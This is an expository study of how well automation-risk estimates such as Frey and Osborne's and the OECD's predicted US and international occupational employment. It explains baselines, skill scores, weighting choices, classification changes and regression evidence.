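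In the 2010 SOC, personal care aides (39-9021) were among the personal service occupations. Home health aides (31-1011), who do similar work with some basic medical tasks, were among the healthcare support occupations. Frey and Osborne gave the two occupations separate probabilities, one above their 0.7 cut-off and the other below.

The first difficulty comes in 2017, before any change of code. The BLS had begun moving some employers out of the industry "private households", which OEWS does not cover, and into services for elderly and disabled people, which it does. It kept these employers out of the 2015 and 2016 estimates and included them from May 2017, so the estimated number of aides could rise that year without any new hiring. *US Home Care Workers* (2019) notes this change alongside its figures for 2008 to 2018. PHI, the American organisation that published the report and studies care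 jobs, adds that the figures omit aides whom families hire directly, in what it calls the gray market.

The 2018 SOC moved personal care aides from personal services to healthcare support. Anyone comparing broad groups across that change will see personal services shrink and healthcare support grow, although the aides are doing the same work. In May 2019, OEWS also stopped publishing separate numbers for personal care aides and home health aides. According to the BLS, the combined category had 3.16 million jobs that year and 4.3 million in May 2025, making it the largest occupation in the country.

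Home care employment grew by 36% in six years, but OEWS combines two home care occupations, so it can't show how much of the growth was in the one that Frey and Osborne considered at high risk. A checker could drop both occupations, but that would remove the biggest source of new jobs in the data. Averaging the two probabilities keeps those jobs but tests a forecast that Frey and Osborne didn't make. Splitting the total in the 2018 proportions assumes that both occupations grew at the same rate, when the check is meant to test whether they did.

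Changes to the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) make many occupations hard to compare over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could not compare 81 of 840 occupations between 2004 and 2014 because of the 2010 SOC. When it evaluated its projections for 2012 to 2022, the BLS kept only the occupations whose codes matched one to one, but it used a different approach for 2014 to 2024. Handel could follow 669 of the 821 occupations in the 2000 SOC from 1999 to 2018.

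A check that uses only perfect matches probably tends to leave out the occupations that have changed most. Statisticians create a category when a kind of work has grown enough to need one, and merge categories that have become too small or too hard to tell apart. Data scientists, for example, have no OEWS figures before May 2021.

Broady and colleagues began in 2019 because the BLS started moving to the 2018 SOC after the 2018 estimates, and the later start let them match more occupations. The decision was reasonable, but it excluded the first six years after Frey and Osborne published, and their data begin just before a pandemic. The first two years of their data still use a mix of old and new codes.

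### Which years to compare

The choice of years can change which group of occupations appears to have done better. Broady and colleagues also use a newer score of how well AI suits each occupation, which Microsoft researchers derived from 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. They report yearly employment for 35 occupations with the lowest scores, mostly manual work, and 38 with the highest, such as writing, sales and customer service. Recalculating growth to 2024 from different starting years gives this:

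| Starting year | Lowest AI scores | Highest AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −1.3% | +4.1% |
| 2020 | +9.1% | +8.6% |
| 2021 | +10.0% | +7.5% |

The occupations that AI suits best did better than others when employment is measured from 2019, but worse when it is measured from 2020 or 2021. Neither result is strong evidence about AI, because manual jobs lost more employment to the pandemic in 2020 and then had more to regain. 2019 is the better starting point because it allows a comparison between two normal years. Handel similarly used the BLS projections for 2019 to 2029 rather than the ones that started in 2020.

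The recession of 2008 and 2009 causes the same problem for checks of Frey and Osborne. A hypothetical factory occupation with 100,000 workers in 2007, 80,000 in 2010 and 90,000 in 2019 grew by 12.5% measured from 2010, Frey and Osborne's base year, but shrank by 10% measured from 2007. Starting in 2010 matches the study, but it makes occupations that lost many jobs in the recession look stronger than they are.

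A boom at the start of a window can mislead in the opposite direction. The number of loan officers rose 49% between 1999 and 2009, after years of heavy mortgage lending, and fell 3.5% between 2008 and 2018. The end of the housing boom is at least as likely a cause of that decline as online lending, which someone who saw only the second decade might blame.

### Counting occupations or counting jobs

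Anyone checking a scenario also has to decide whether to weight all occupations equally or give larger ones more weight. Broady and colleagues weight them equally. They find that employment in 36 occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high risk fell by an average of 3% between 2019 and 2024. One of the 36, fashion and other models, grew by 131%. Models hold a few thousand jobs but have the same weight in the average as industrial truck operators, who hold roughly 600,000. Without models, the average decline is about 6%.

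Weighting by jobs removes that problem but makes the score depend mostly on a few dozen large occupations. The median American occupation had about 54,000 jobs in 2019, and the smaller half of all occupations together held only a few percent of employment. A method could therefore misjudge hundreds of small occupations with little effect on its score.

Between 1999 and 2018, 13% of the jobs in small occupations (under 50,000 jobs) were in occupations that shrank by at least a quarter per decade, compared with 5% of the jobs in large occupations (over 250,000). Survey error probably explains part of the gap, because estimates based on fewer responses vary more. A check that weights occupations by employment will show less decline than an unweighted check of the same data.

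The 47% is a share of jobs, so a check of it should weight each occupation by its number of jobs. For the ranking of 702 occupations, there is a good case for counting each one equally, with some protection against outliers such as the occupation "models". It is sensible to publish both results and explain any difference.

### Numbers or shares

In the projections files, cashiers increased from 3.55 million in 2008 to 3.65 million in 2018. Frey and Osborne's workshop had labelled cashiers as automatable, so on a simple test of direction the label looks wrong. But total employment grew faster than the number of cashiers. The change in an occupation's share of all jobs is:

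Change in share = (1 + growth of the occupation) / (1 + growth of all jobs) − 1

For cashiers this is 1.028 / 1.066 − 1, or −3.6%. Measured by share, cashiers declined and the label looks right.

Employment shares remove the effect of population growth, which raises demand for nearly every kind of work and has little to do with automation. They also make decades easier to compare. Total employment grew by 10.5% from 1999 to 2009 and 6.6% from 2008 to 2018, and the BLS projected 3.7% growth for 2019 to 2029. An occupation that grew by 5% would have lost share in the first period but would gain share in the last if the projection held.

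An occupation's share of employment can fall even when it loses no jobs, because shares always add up to 100%. If home care added a million jobs and every other occupation stayed the same size, all their shares would fall. A falling share is reasonable evidence that demand for an occupation has lagged, but not that the occupation has lost jobs. A study that warned of job losses should be tested against the number of jobs.

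### How fast occupations normally change

Handel's most useful contribution is a record of how fast occupations normally grow or shrink. He took the 669 occupations he could follow in OEWS from 1999 to 2018 and converted each one's growth to a rate per decade. Total employment in these occupations grew by 17% over the period. The rows below overlap.

| Change per decade, 1999–2018 | Occupations | Share of occupations | Share of 1999 jobs |
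|---|---|---|---|
| Shrank by 50% or more | 21 | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Shrank by 25% or more | 101 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| Changed by no more than 10% | 207 | 30.9% | 51.2% |
| Changed by no more than 30% | 463 | 69.3% | 83.0% |
| Grew by 50% or more | 55 | 8.2% | 2.7% |

Many occupations shrank, but steep decline was rare, especially in occupations that employ many people. Adding up Handel's finer bands gives 282 shrinking occupations, which made up 42% of the total and held a third of the jobs. Someone who predicted in 1999 that randomly chosen occupations would shrink would therefore have been right about four times in ten.

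Handel compares this record with the pace of decline that the 47% would imply if it meant lost jobs, a reading that Frey and Osborne disclaimed. An occupation that lost 47% of its jobs in 20 years would shrink by about 27% per decade, or 3% a year. Shrinking by 25% per decade would come close, with a loss of 44% over 20 years. Only 9% of jobs in 1999 were in occupations that went on to shrink at roughly that pace or faster.

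That comparison slightly favours the sceptics, because jobs can also disappear from occupations that shrink slowly. A fairer one adds up the jobs lost in all shrinking occupations. Taking the midpoint of each of Handel's bands, and assuming that the fastest-shrinking occupations lost 60% per decade, gives a total loss of roughly 10% of the 1999 jobs over 20 years. The period included two recessions and the spread of the internet through offices and shops. A 47% loss over the same time would be nearly five times as large.

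## The simple forecasts any method must beat

One simple forecast in 2014 would have been that every American occupation would still have the same share of all jobs in 2024. It requires no theory or knowledge of technology, and it would have put about 89% of jobs in the right occupation. Most occupations change slowly, so a method can look accurate just by forecasting little change. To be useful, a method must beat simple forecasts like this one, called baselines.

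Four baselines suit the automation estimates: constant shares, the continuation of past trends, the standard classification of routine work, and the BLS's official projections.

### The skill score

The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes:

Skill score = 1 − (forecast's error / baseline's error)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, one that is only as good as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. The BLS measures error by taking the gap between each occupation's projected and actual share of jobs and adding up the gaps. Here is how that works in an invented economy with three occupations:

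| Occupation | Share at the start | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| Office | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| Factory | 20% | 21% | 18% |

The constant-share baseline misses by 6, 4 and 2 percentage points, a total of 12. The forecast misses by 4, 1 and 3 points, a total of 8. The forecast's skill score is 1 − 8/12, or 33%, even though it predicted that factory work would grow and factory work shrank. The total error counts each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the occupation with too few, so constant shares put 6% of jobs in the wrong occupation, half of their total error.

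### The official projections against constant shares

The BLS projections are the most elaborate of the four baselines. As Atalay explains in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (2020), the agency projects the whole economy, then each industry's output and the workers needed to produce it. It then divides those workers among occupations using a table of staffing shares. Flight attendants, for example, made up 25.8% of workers in scheduled air transport in 2019. If the BLS expected airlines to add 10,000 jobs with unchanged staffing, it would give 2,580 of them to flight attendants. It also adjusts the staffing shares where its analysts expect them to change.

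The BLS compares its results with constant shares because, it says, every comparable projection derives in some way from its own. The errors in the table come from BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22 and its evaluation for 2014–24, and the skill scores are calculated from those errors.

| Period | Level | BLS error | Constant-share error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–22 | Detailed occupations | 17.1 | 17.8 | 4% |
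| 2014–24 | Detailed occupations | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 22 major groups | 8.7 | 10.1 | 14% |
| 2014–24 | 22 major groups | 9.6 | 11.5 | 17% |

A large government programme with the best data in the country reduced forecast error by less than a tenth compared with assuming no change in the mix of occupations. Its forecasts were more accurate than that assumption for 58% of detailed occupations in both the earlier period (432 of 748) and the later one (475 of 820).

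The rise from 4% to 7% may not mean that the projections improved, because only the later evaluation includes occupations whose codes had changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics merged some of them and split others according to past employment ratios.

The BLS projections do better for major groups because errors for similar occupations partly cancel out. Almost all of their gain over constant shares comes from a few groups. In 2012–22, office, production and sales work accounted for 1.3 points of the 1.4-point gain. In 2014–24, office work, production work and healthcare practitioners accounted for 1.7 of 1.9 points. Office and production work had been losing share for years, so much of the BLS's skill may come from recognising old trends. Its largest error in both periods was for management, where constant shares were slightly closer.

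Comparing shares also excludes the BLS's errors about the size of the economy. The BLS projected average growth of 6.5% for 2014–24, but actual growth was 12.9%, a difference the agency attributes to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic.

### Why direction is easy to get right

The BLS got the direction of change right for 77% of major groups in 2012–22 and 86% in 2014–24. These figures look far better than the skill scores because most groups grow in most decades. Only four of the 22 groups shrank in 2014–24, so a forecast of growth for every group would have been right for 18 of them, or 82%. The BLS was right for 19, one more than that forecast.

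Even that lead is doubtful, because the BLS's published counts do not fit its 86%. It projected that two groups would decline, and four did. If both of its two were among the four, it got 20 groups right (91%). If only one was, it got 18 right (82%), and if neither was, 16 (73%). None of these is the 19 that 86% requires. Either one of the counts is wrong or the BLS calculated the percentage another way. Its tables do not show which, because they give errors in shares and not each group's growth. By its own counts, the BLS got between two more and two fewer groups right than the "everything grows" forecast.

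A harder test is whether a forecaster can predict which occupations will grow faster than the economy as a whole, because no one can pass it by predicting growth for every occupation. Tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that it was right 67% of the time for 2012–22, 52% for 2008–18, and 57% in an older evaluation. BLS describes the 67% as a result for occupational groups, but no number of groups out of 22 gives that percentage, so it probably counted detailed occupations.

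The record on shrinking occupations matters most for automation. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS Projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) compares the agency's projections for 1984–95 with what happened. All nine major groups moved in the projected direction. Of 348 detailed occupations, 231 grew, and the BLS had projected growth for 215 of them. The other 117 shrank, but the BLS had projected a decline for only 37, about a third. It was right about the direction for 72% of the occupations, while a forecast that every occupation would grow would have been right for 66%.

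In 1984 the BLS correctly expected word processors to reduce the need for typists, but it underestimated the effect. It projected that typing jobs would grow by 3.5%, and they fell by 28%. Across all occupations, the largest source of error was projecting how each industry's mix of occupations would change, which is the part of the calculation that new technology affects most directly.

### Continuing past trends

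A forecaster can also assume that each occupation's share will keep changing at its past rate:

Future share = current share × (current share / past share)^(years ahead / years back)

One simple forecast assumes that each occupation's share of jobs will keep changing at its past percentage rate. An occupation that fell from 10% to 9% of jobs over eight years would fall to about 8% over the next nine. The forecast uses a constant percentage rate because a straight line would eventually give a shrinking occupation a negative share. The forecaster then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%.

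Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, used trends from 1972 to 1980 to predict 1989 employment in 12 major occupational groups. The average error was 6.5% of a group's 1980 employment, compared with 13.6% for a forecast that held each group's share of employment constant, so the trend forecast had a skill score of 52%.

Bishop and Carter compare their 6.5% error with an error of about 13% in the projections that the BLS published in 1981. The comparison is a little unfair, because those projections started from 1978 and covered two more years. They had 37% less error than a forecast of equal growth over the same period. Earlier BLS projections, which extended trends from the censuses, did better, with 59% less error for 1966–75 and 45% less for 1970–80. By 1981 the BLS had only one round of a new employer survey for most industries and mostly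 held staffing shares constant. Bishop and Carter conclude that forecasters should assume stable trends rather than stable shares, unless they have evidence to the contrary.

Bishop and Carter's own result was partly luck. Their trends ended in 1980, a recession year. Recessions cut blue-collar jobs more than white-collar ones, so the trends exaggerated the shift to white-collar work. This made the forecast more accurate, because managerial and professional jobs grew unusually fast in the 1980s. When Bishop and Carter corrected for the business cycle, which should improve a forecast, the error rose to 8.4%. Their trends also missed the slowdown in clerical job growth that followed the spread of the microcomputer, because businesses had bought only 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, too few to affect the trend.

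More recent evidence is much less favourable to trend forecasts. *Estimating Occupational Employment* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) compares three forecasts of employment growth from 2014 to 2024 for 647 occupations in 36 states. One carries forward each occupation's growth from 2009 to 2014, and the other two are projections by the BLS and by the states.

| Forecast | Average error (points) | Correlation with actual growth | Direction right |
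|---|---|---|---|
| BLS national projections | 28.2 | 0.23 | About 60% |
| State projections | 28.5 | 0.27 | About 60% |
| Past trend | 34.7 | 0.04 | About 50% |

The BLS projections have a skill score of 19% against the trend forecast. The trend forecast came closest on average, predicting 8.7% growth against an actual 8.3%, but it was almost useless for predicting how growth would differ between occupations. None of the three forecasts is much help to someone choosing a career in a particular state, since the typical error is more than three times the average growth. In every state, truck driving grew faster than all three forecasts predicted, and its growth exceeded even the average state projection by more than 15 percentage points.

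The two studies probably disagree because they extend different trends. National trends in 12 broad groups reflect slow changes in what people buy and how firms work. A five-year trend in one occupation in one state contains a lot of survey noise, and extending it doubles the noise. The 2009 to 2014 period also began in the aftermath of a recession. A fair trend baseline for the automation estimates would use national data and a longer period that starts and ends in normal years.

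### Routine work

A forecaster in 2010 could simply have predicted that routine occupations would lose share. Atalay measures routineness with an index by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which adds an occupation's O*NET scores for routine tasks and subtracts its scores for non-routine ones.

The correlation between this index and Frey and Osborne's probabilities is 0.79 across about 100 groups of occupations. Squaring it shows that the two measures share about 62% of their variation, although Frey and Osborne presented their estimate as a departure from the routine-work view. Whether their probabilities still help to explain employment once routine work is in the regression is therefore a stricter test than whether they help at all. Atalay gives no figure for how well routineness alone predicted growth, but does for several other measures:

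| Measure | Variation in growth explained, 2010–19 |
|---|---|
| BLS projections | 25.6% |
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 18.5% |
| Risk of moving abroad | 6.5% |
| BLS projections and Frey and Osborne together | 33.9% |

For 2000–10, the BLS projections explained 16.3%.

These percentages are not a like-for-like comparison. The BLS projections are already growth rates, and the line that best fits them to the outcomes has a slope of 1.08 and an intercept near zero, so they needed almost no adjustment. Frey and Osborne's probabilities are not growth rates, and Atalay's regression converted them into growth rates using the actual results of the 2010s, which nobody had in 2010. So the 18.5% shows that the probabilities put occupations in a useful order, but it overstates how well anyone could have forecast with them.

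The BLS's 25.6% also looks much better than its skill scores of 4% and 7%, mainly because of how Atalay measured it. The 25.6% is a reduction in squared error, equivalent to cutting the typical error by only about 14%, much like the BLS's own result for major groups. Atalay also used 100 groups instead of about 800 occupations, and notes that every measure predicts less well at the finer level. Atalay's data stop in 2019, so the pandemic does not affect them.

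### The Occupational Outlook Handbook

Most people see the BLS projections in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a careers guide the agency has published since the 1940s. Older editions described each occupation's prospects with labels such as "faster than average", while newer ones give percentages.

*Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (BLS, 2003) compares the growth labels in the 1990–91 *Occupational Outlook Handbook* with what happened to employment in 338 occupations. The six labels ranged from "much faster than average" to "decline". The label was correct for 87 occupations and one category off for another 100. Random labels would have been correct for about 56. Twelve occupations had outcomes at the opposite extreme from their label, such as shrinking after being labeled "much faster than average".

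The economist Maxim Massenkoff studied a much longer run of Handbook editions, with projections from the 1940s to the 1990s. According to a published summary of *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of NPR's podcast The Indicator from Planet Money, the Handbook was right about whether an occupation would grow or shrink roughly 70% of the time. The third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57% over two decades, and the third with the worst grew by 12%. The Handbook clearly helped to rank occupations, though a poor outlook usually meant slow growth rather than decline.

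Massenkoff judges the official forecasts less favorably. In a 2026 paper for the AI company Anthropic, he and Peter McCrory cite this research as showing that the forecasts got the direction right but added little to a straight-line extension of past trends. That conclusion fits the 1980s better than it fits the Cleveland Fed's results. The disagreement is a good reason to test automation estimates against both the trend and the BLS projections.

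*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2019) matches the outlook labels from the 1986–87 Handbook to Swedish occupations. The American labels strongly predicted Swedish employment growth up to 2013. But in occupations that had lost more than a quarter of their American jobs since the mid-1980s, Swedish employment ended up about 53% lower relative to other occupations. The gap was still about 36% after controlling for the labels and each occupation's initial size and earlier growth. A forecast based on the Handbook and the earlier trend would therefore have missed much of the decline.

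### How predictable occupations are

A low skill score can mean that little changed or that the changes were hard to foresee. In 2014–24, a forecast that held each occupation's share of employment constant misplaced about 10.6% of jobs, and the BLS projections misplaced about 9.8%. The mix of occupations therefore changed by roughly one job in ten, and the BLS anticipated only a small part of that change.

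No forecaster could have anticipated all of the measured change, because some of it is survey error and some comes from new codes and estimation methods. The best possible skill score is therefore below 100%, though nobody knows by how much. Part of the BLS's error in both periods also arose because the pandemic made conditions depart from the scenario it had assumed.

The gradual shift away from office and production work is fairly predictable, and so is much of the growth in healthcare. Employment in single occupations is much harder to predict, especially when a new technology changes how industries staff themselves. In 2010 the BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the decade, but it fell by almost half.

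An automation estimate that beat constant shares by 10% for detailed occupations would have done better than the BLS did in either period. But an estimate can score respectably by rating clerks and factory workers as risky and nurses as safe, which the routine-work index and old trends already did. Evaluators should therefore compare it with the strongest baseline available at the time and credit it only for any further reduction in error.

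## Did the more exposed occupations grow more slowly?

The American occupations that Frey and Osborne rated at higher risk of automation grew more slowly in the five years after their study came out. The difference was small, and most of it disappears after controlling for how routine each occupation's work is. An OECD study of 21 countries found a much larger difference and concluded that the OECD's own estimates were good predictors. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different data and only one of them compared the predictions with a baseline.

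### Testing an order

Researchers usually test whether a ranking was right by comparing the average growth of a riskier group and a safer group, calculating a rank correlation, or fitting a regression. Five American occupations illustrate each test below, with probabilities from Frey and Osborne and employment changes from Broady and colleagues.

| Occupation | Probability of automation | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
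|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | −8% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | −7% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | +26% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | +4% |

The two occupations above the 0.7 cut-off shrank by 29.5% on average, and the other three grew by 7.7%, a gap of 37 percentage points. This calculation ignores differences within each group, so telemarketers and dishwashers count as equally at risk. Moving the cut-off can also change the result.

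A rank correlation uses the whole order. The checker ranks the occupations by risk and again by growth, takes the difference d between each occupation's two ranks, and calculates:

Rank correlation = 1 − (6 × Σd²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of occupations. The result is −1 if every riskier occupation grew less than every safer one, and about 0 if the ranking is useless. The five occupations get 1 − (6 × 38) / (5 × 24), or −0.9, because only management analysts and writers are in the wrong order. The measure uses only the order of the changes, so telemarketers would count the same if they had lost 9% of their jobs instead of 51%. In its usual form, it also gives small and large occupations equal weight.

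A regression fits a line, growth = a + b × probability. The coefficient b is the predicted growth of an occupation rated 1 minus that of an occupation rated 0. The researcher can give large occupations more weight, and add other variables to see whether the probabilities still help predict growth after accounting for them. A straight line treats a move from 0.1 to 0.2 the same as a move from 0.8 to 0.9, which is an awkward assumption when the probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1.

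Adding fashion and other models (probability 0.98, growth of 131%) to the five occupations raises the high-risk group's average growth to 24%, above that of the low-risk group. The rank correlation weakens to −0.37 but stays negative, so the two tests now give opposite results.

None of these tests separates automation from the other reasons an occupation can shrink.

### Frey and Osborne's ranking, 2013 to 2018

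Coelli and Borland ran the fullest check of the ranking. They used BLS figures for all 702 occupations except hunters and trappers, for whom the BLS reports no employment. Their main window, 2013 to 2018, avoids both changes to the occupational codes. They weighted each occupation by its 2013 employment, so larger occupations count for more in the results.

Employment in the occupations rated 0.7 or above grew by about 7.4% over the five years, against 10.9% in the rest. The gap of 3.5 points has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a gap this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the ranking were unrelated to employment growth.

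Personal care aides raised growth in the high-risk group. Frey and Osborne put them above the cut-off, and their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. Without them, high-risk employment would have grown by roughly 6%. Part of the increase in aides occurred because the BLS started counting some home care employers in 2017, so the true gap was probably a little wider than 3.5 points.

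The full set of probabilities predicts growth better than the cut-off does. For each regression, the table gives the coefficient on Frey and Osborne's probability, its standard error in brackets, and the share of the variation in growth explained.

| Included in the regression | Coefficient, 2013–18 | Explained | Coefficient, 2010–18 | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | −6.59 (2.40) | 2.4% | −7.05 (3.87) | 1.0% |
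| Probability and routine-work categories | −2.69 (2.85) | 8.4% | +1.90 (4.73) | 6.3% |
| Routine-work categories only | | 8.2% | | 6.2% |
| Probability and routine index | −1.59 (4.19) | 5.4% | −0.63 (6.86) | 2.5% |
| Routine index only | | 5.3% | | 2.5% |

On their own, higher automation probabilities had a statistically significant association with slower growth from 2013 to 2018, with a coefficient almost three times its standard error. The fitted line gives growth of 13.0% for an occupation rated 0 and still gives 6.6% for one rated 0.98, such as bookkeeping clerks.

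The link was also weak, explaining 2.4% of the variation. That cuts the typical error by only about 1% compared with assuming that all occupations grow at the same rate, as the constant-share baseline does. As with Atalay's regression, even that small gain relies on a slope fitted to the actual results.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed the routine-work categories in 2003, before Frey and Osborne's study. They divided jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is cognitive or manual. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1% from 2013 to 2018, while the other three kinds grew by 11 to 12%. When Coelli and Borland added these categories to the regression, the coefficient on Frey and Osborne's probabilities shrank by more than half and became indistinguishable from zero. Adding the probabilities to a regression that already included the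 categories raised the share of variation explained only from 8.2% to 8.4%.

The reason is that the two measures overlap. Frey and Osborne's method put 81% of routine cognitive jobs at high risk, but only 12% of non-routine cognitive ones, such as management and professional work. The slow growth of office and sales jobs therefore counted in favor of their ranking, though the older categories had already singled out those jobs. The method also put 61% of routine manual and 49% of non-routine manual jobs at high risk, but both grew about as fast as professional work in these years.

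Coelli and Borland got much the same result with a separate index of how routine an occupation's tasks are. That check covers only 666 occupations, because the index is based on job descriptions from the 1970s and has no scores for newer occupations, which are mostly in computing and medicine.

They conclude that the probabilities do not improve a forecast of employment, which is sound practical advice. But the probabilities may still have contained something new, because they overlap so much with the categories that a regression has trouble separating the contributions of the two. With the categories included, the plausible range for the coefficient runs from about −8 to +3, which still includes the original −6.59.

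The longer check starts in 2010, Frey and Osborne's base year. On their own, the probabilities fall just short of statistical significance. The coefficient turns positive when the regression also includes the categories, so within each category the riskier occupations grew slightly faster, if anything. This test is weaker than the five-year one because of the large standard errors, the recession and the mixed codes of 2010, but it does not support the ranking.

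Coelli and Borland also asked whether Frey and Osborne's theory was sound but their hand labels were at fault. Frey and Osborne argued that work needing dexterity would resist automation, yet their probabilities came out higher for such work. As the theory predicted, employment in the third of jobs needing the least dexterity and the least work in cramped spaces grew 6.3 points more slowly than in the middle third (standard error 3.2). The theory may therefore have been a better guide than the labels. The evidence is mixed, however, because employment in the third needing the most dexterity also grew slightly more slowly than in the middle third.

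*Oops* (2022), an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a cruder check using data to the end of 2021. It reports a correlation of 0.26 between the probabilities and job change, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. ITIF calls this a "negative correlation" between risk and job loss, which would mean that risky occupations lost fewer jobs, but then explains that they were slightly more likely to lose them. It gives more weight to two occupations at the ends of the ranking. Insurance underwriters, rated among the riskiest, grew by 16.4%, and recreational therapists, rated the safest, shrank by 8.9%. Two occupations out of several hundred are weak evidence about the ranking, even when they come from its extremes.

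### The OECD's riskier and safer halves

Georgieff and Milanez tested Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates instead of Frey and Osborne's. For each of 38 occupational groups, they took the share of workers whose jobs had an automation probability above 70%, averaged across countries. This share ranged from 1.1% for chief executives and senior officials to 50.1% for food preparation assistants. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of the groups and 18% in the safer half.

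These averages give every group equal weight. Measured this way, employment in the 21 countries grew by 12% on average. Weighting the groups by their number of jobs lowers the figure to 8.4%, so the small groups must have grown faster than the large ones. The brief doesn't show how weighting would change the gap between 6% and 18%.

Individual groups followed the pattern less closely than the gap between the halves suggests. The OECD's charts rank the 38 groups by risk and by growth, and the correlation between the two rankings is −0.38. Food preparation assistants, the riskiest group, had the second-fastest growth, behind information technology professionals. Leaving out food preparation assistants strengthens the correlation to −0.49.

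Across countries, by contrast, employment did not grow more slowly where more jobs were at high risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini had put that share at 6.5% in Norway and 34.6% in Slovakia. Georgieff and Milanez found no sign of slower growth after allowing for national wealth, taxes, regulation and labour market policies, and the countries hit hardest by the financial crisis were not the ones with the riskiest jobs. According to the OECD's web page for their study, employment actually grew faster in the countries with higher risk.

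One possible explanation is that automation raised productivity and so lowered prices, which increased demand enough to replace the lost jobs. Georgieff and Milanez offer suggestive evidence for this: labour productivity rose faster in the riskier countries, and the countries that added the most robots did not have slower employment growth. With only 21 countries, the test could easily miss a modest effect in either direction. Still, the national percentages that made the headlines did not help identify which countries would struggle to create jobs.

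Georgieff and Milanez also looked at job tenure, the time workers have spent with their current employer, and adjusted it for age because an ageing workforce raises tenure. For every 10 points of additional risk, tenure fell by 0.8 percentage points more, or about one month over seven years. The fall was sharper among older workers. The effect is small but in the same direction as the employment result.

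### Why one study approves and the other rejects

Georgieff and Milanez call the OECD's estimates "good predictors" of employment growth across occupations. The title of Coelli and Borland's paper includes the phrase "Why not to rely on."

| | Georgieff and Milanez | Coelli and Borland |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Household surveys, 21 countries, 2012–19 | BLS figures, United States, 2013–18 |
| Risk measure | Share of a group's workers above 70% | One probability per occupation |
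| Detail | 38 groups | 701 occupations |
| Weighting | All groups equal | By number of jobs |
| Growth, riskier and safer | 6% and 18% | 7.4% and 10.9% |
| Gap in yearly growth | About 1.6 points | About 0.7 points |
| Baseline | None | Routine work |

The risk measure probably matters least, because Nedelkoska and Quintini trained their model on the same workshop labels.

The level of detail matters more. The ups and downs of single occupations partly cancel out in broad groups, as they did for the BLS projections, so any sensible ranking looks more accurate. In Atalay's regression on about 100 groups of American occupations, Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 18.5% of the variation in growth from 2010 to 2019. Coelli and Borland found that they explained only 1.0% across 701 occupations over almost the same years. The two calculations may differ in other ways, but the level of detail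 is probably the main reason for the gap. A government planning training places by broad field could reasonably use the broad result, but a school leaver choosing between two particular jobs could not.

The years and places also differ. In the United States, both kinds of manual work grew about as fast as professional work from 2013 to 2018, which gave little support to a ranking that put manual jobs at higher risk. In the 21 countries in the OECD's data, most professional groups grew faster than most manual ones.

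The OECD's safer half contains 19 groups, made up of all 15 groups of managers, professionals and technicians on the list, plus sales workers, personal care workers, customer service clerks and protective services workers. So comparing 6% with 18% comes close to asking whether managers, professionals and technicians grew faster than everyone else. Anyone who had followed the labour market in the previous decades would have expected that without a model of automation. Georgieff and Milanez report no comparison with a baseline of routine work, past trends or education in their brief, so readers can't tell from it whether the estimates would pass the test that Frey and Osborne's failed.

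It is fair to call the estimates "good predictors" of how broad occupational groups ranked in growth, but that is no reason to prefer them to a simple rule that employment of office clerks and factory workers will grow more slowly than that of other groups.

### Seventy occupations, 2019 to 2024

Broady and colleagues most recently checked Frey and Osborne's numbers. They grouped occupations by the usual cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 and averaged the changes in employment from 2019 to 2024 in each group. The medians and rank correlation below come from the changes they list for each occupation.

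| Frey and Osborne's rating | Occupations | Mean change in jobs | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 36 | −3% | −3.5% |
| Moderate risk | 18 | −6% | −7.5% |
| Low risk | 16 | +8% | +0.5% |

The low-risk group did best on both measures, but the moderate-risk occupations lost more than the high-risk ones. Fashion models again distort the mean, and without them the moderate-risk and high-risk groups did equally badly. They have almost no effect on the median. The typical low-risk occupation barely grew, and the group's 8% gain depends on a few occupations, especially prosthodontists (a dental specialty), which grew by 55%, and supervisors of firefighters, which grew by 35%.

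Across all 70 occupations, the rank correlation between automation probability and growth is −0.23, or −0.28 without models. With this many occupations, a ranking unrelated to growth would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.23, in either direction, about one time in 17. This is weak evidence in Frey and Osborne's favour, and the period includes the pandemic.

The sample is a more serious problem than the noise. Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the newer index based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, using lists of the 40 occupations that scored highest on that index and the 40 that scored lowest. They matched 70 of those 80. Their check therefore leaves out every occupation in the middle of the Copilot index and nine tenths of the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated, including registered nurses, cashiers and accountants.

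Choosing occupations this way makes the risk groups hard to compare. Of the 36 high-risk occupations, 21 come from the bottom of the Copilot index and are mostly manual jobs, such as roofers, dishwashers and dredge operators. Of the 16 low-risk ones, 12 come from the top of the index and are mostly writers, academics and analysts. A gap between the groups could reflect how construction and universities fared after the pandemic as easily as it could reflect automation.

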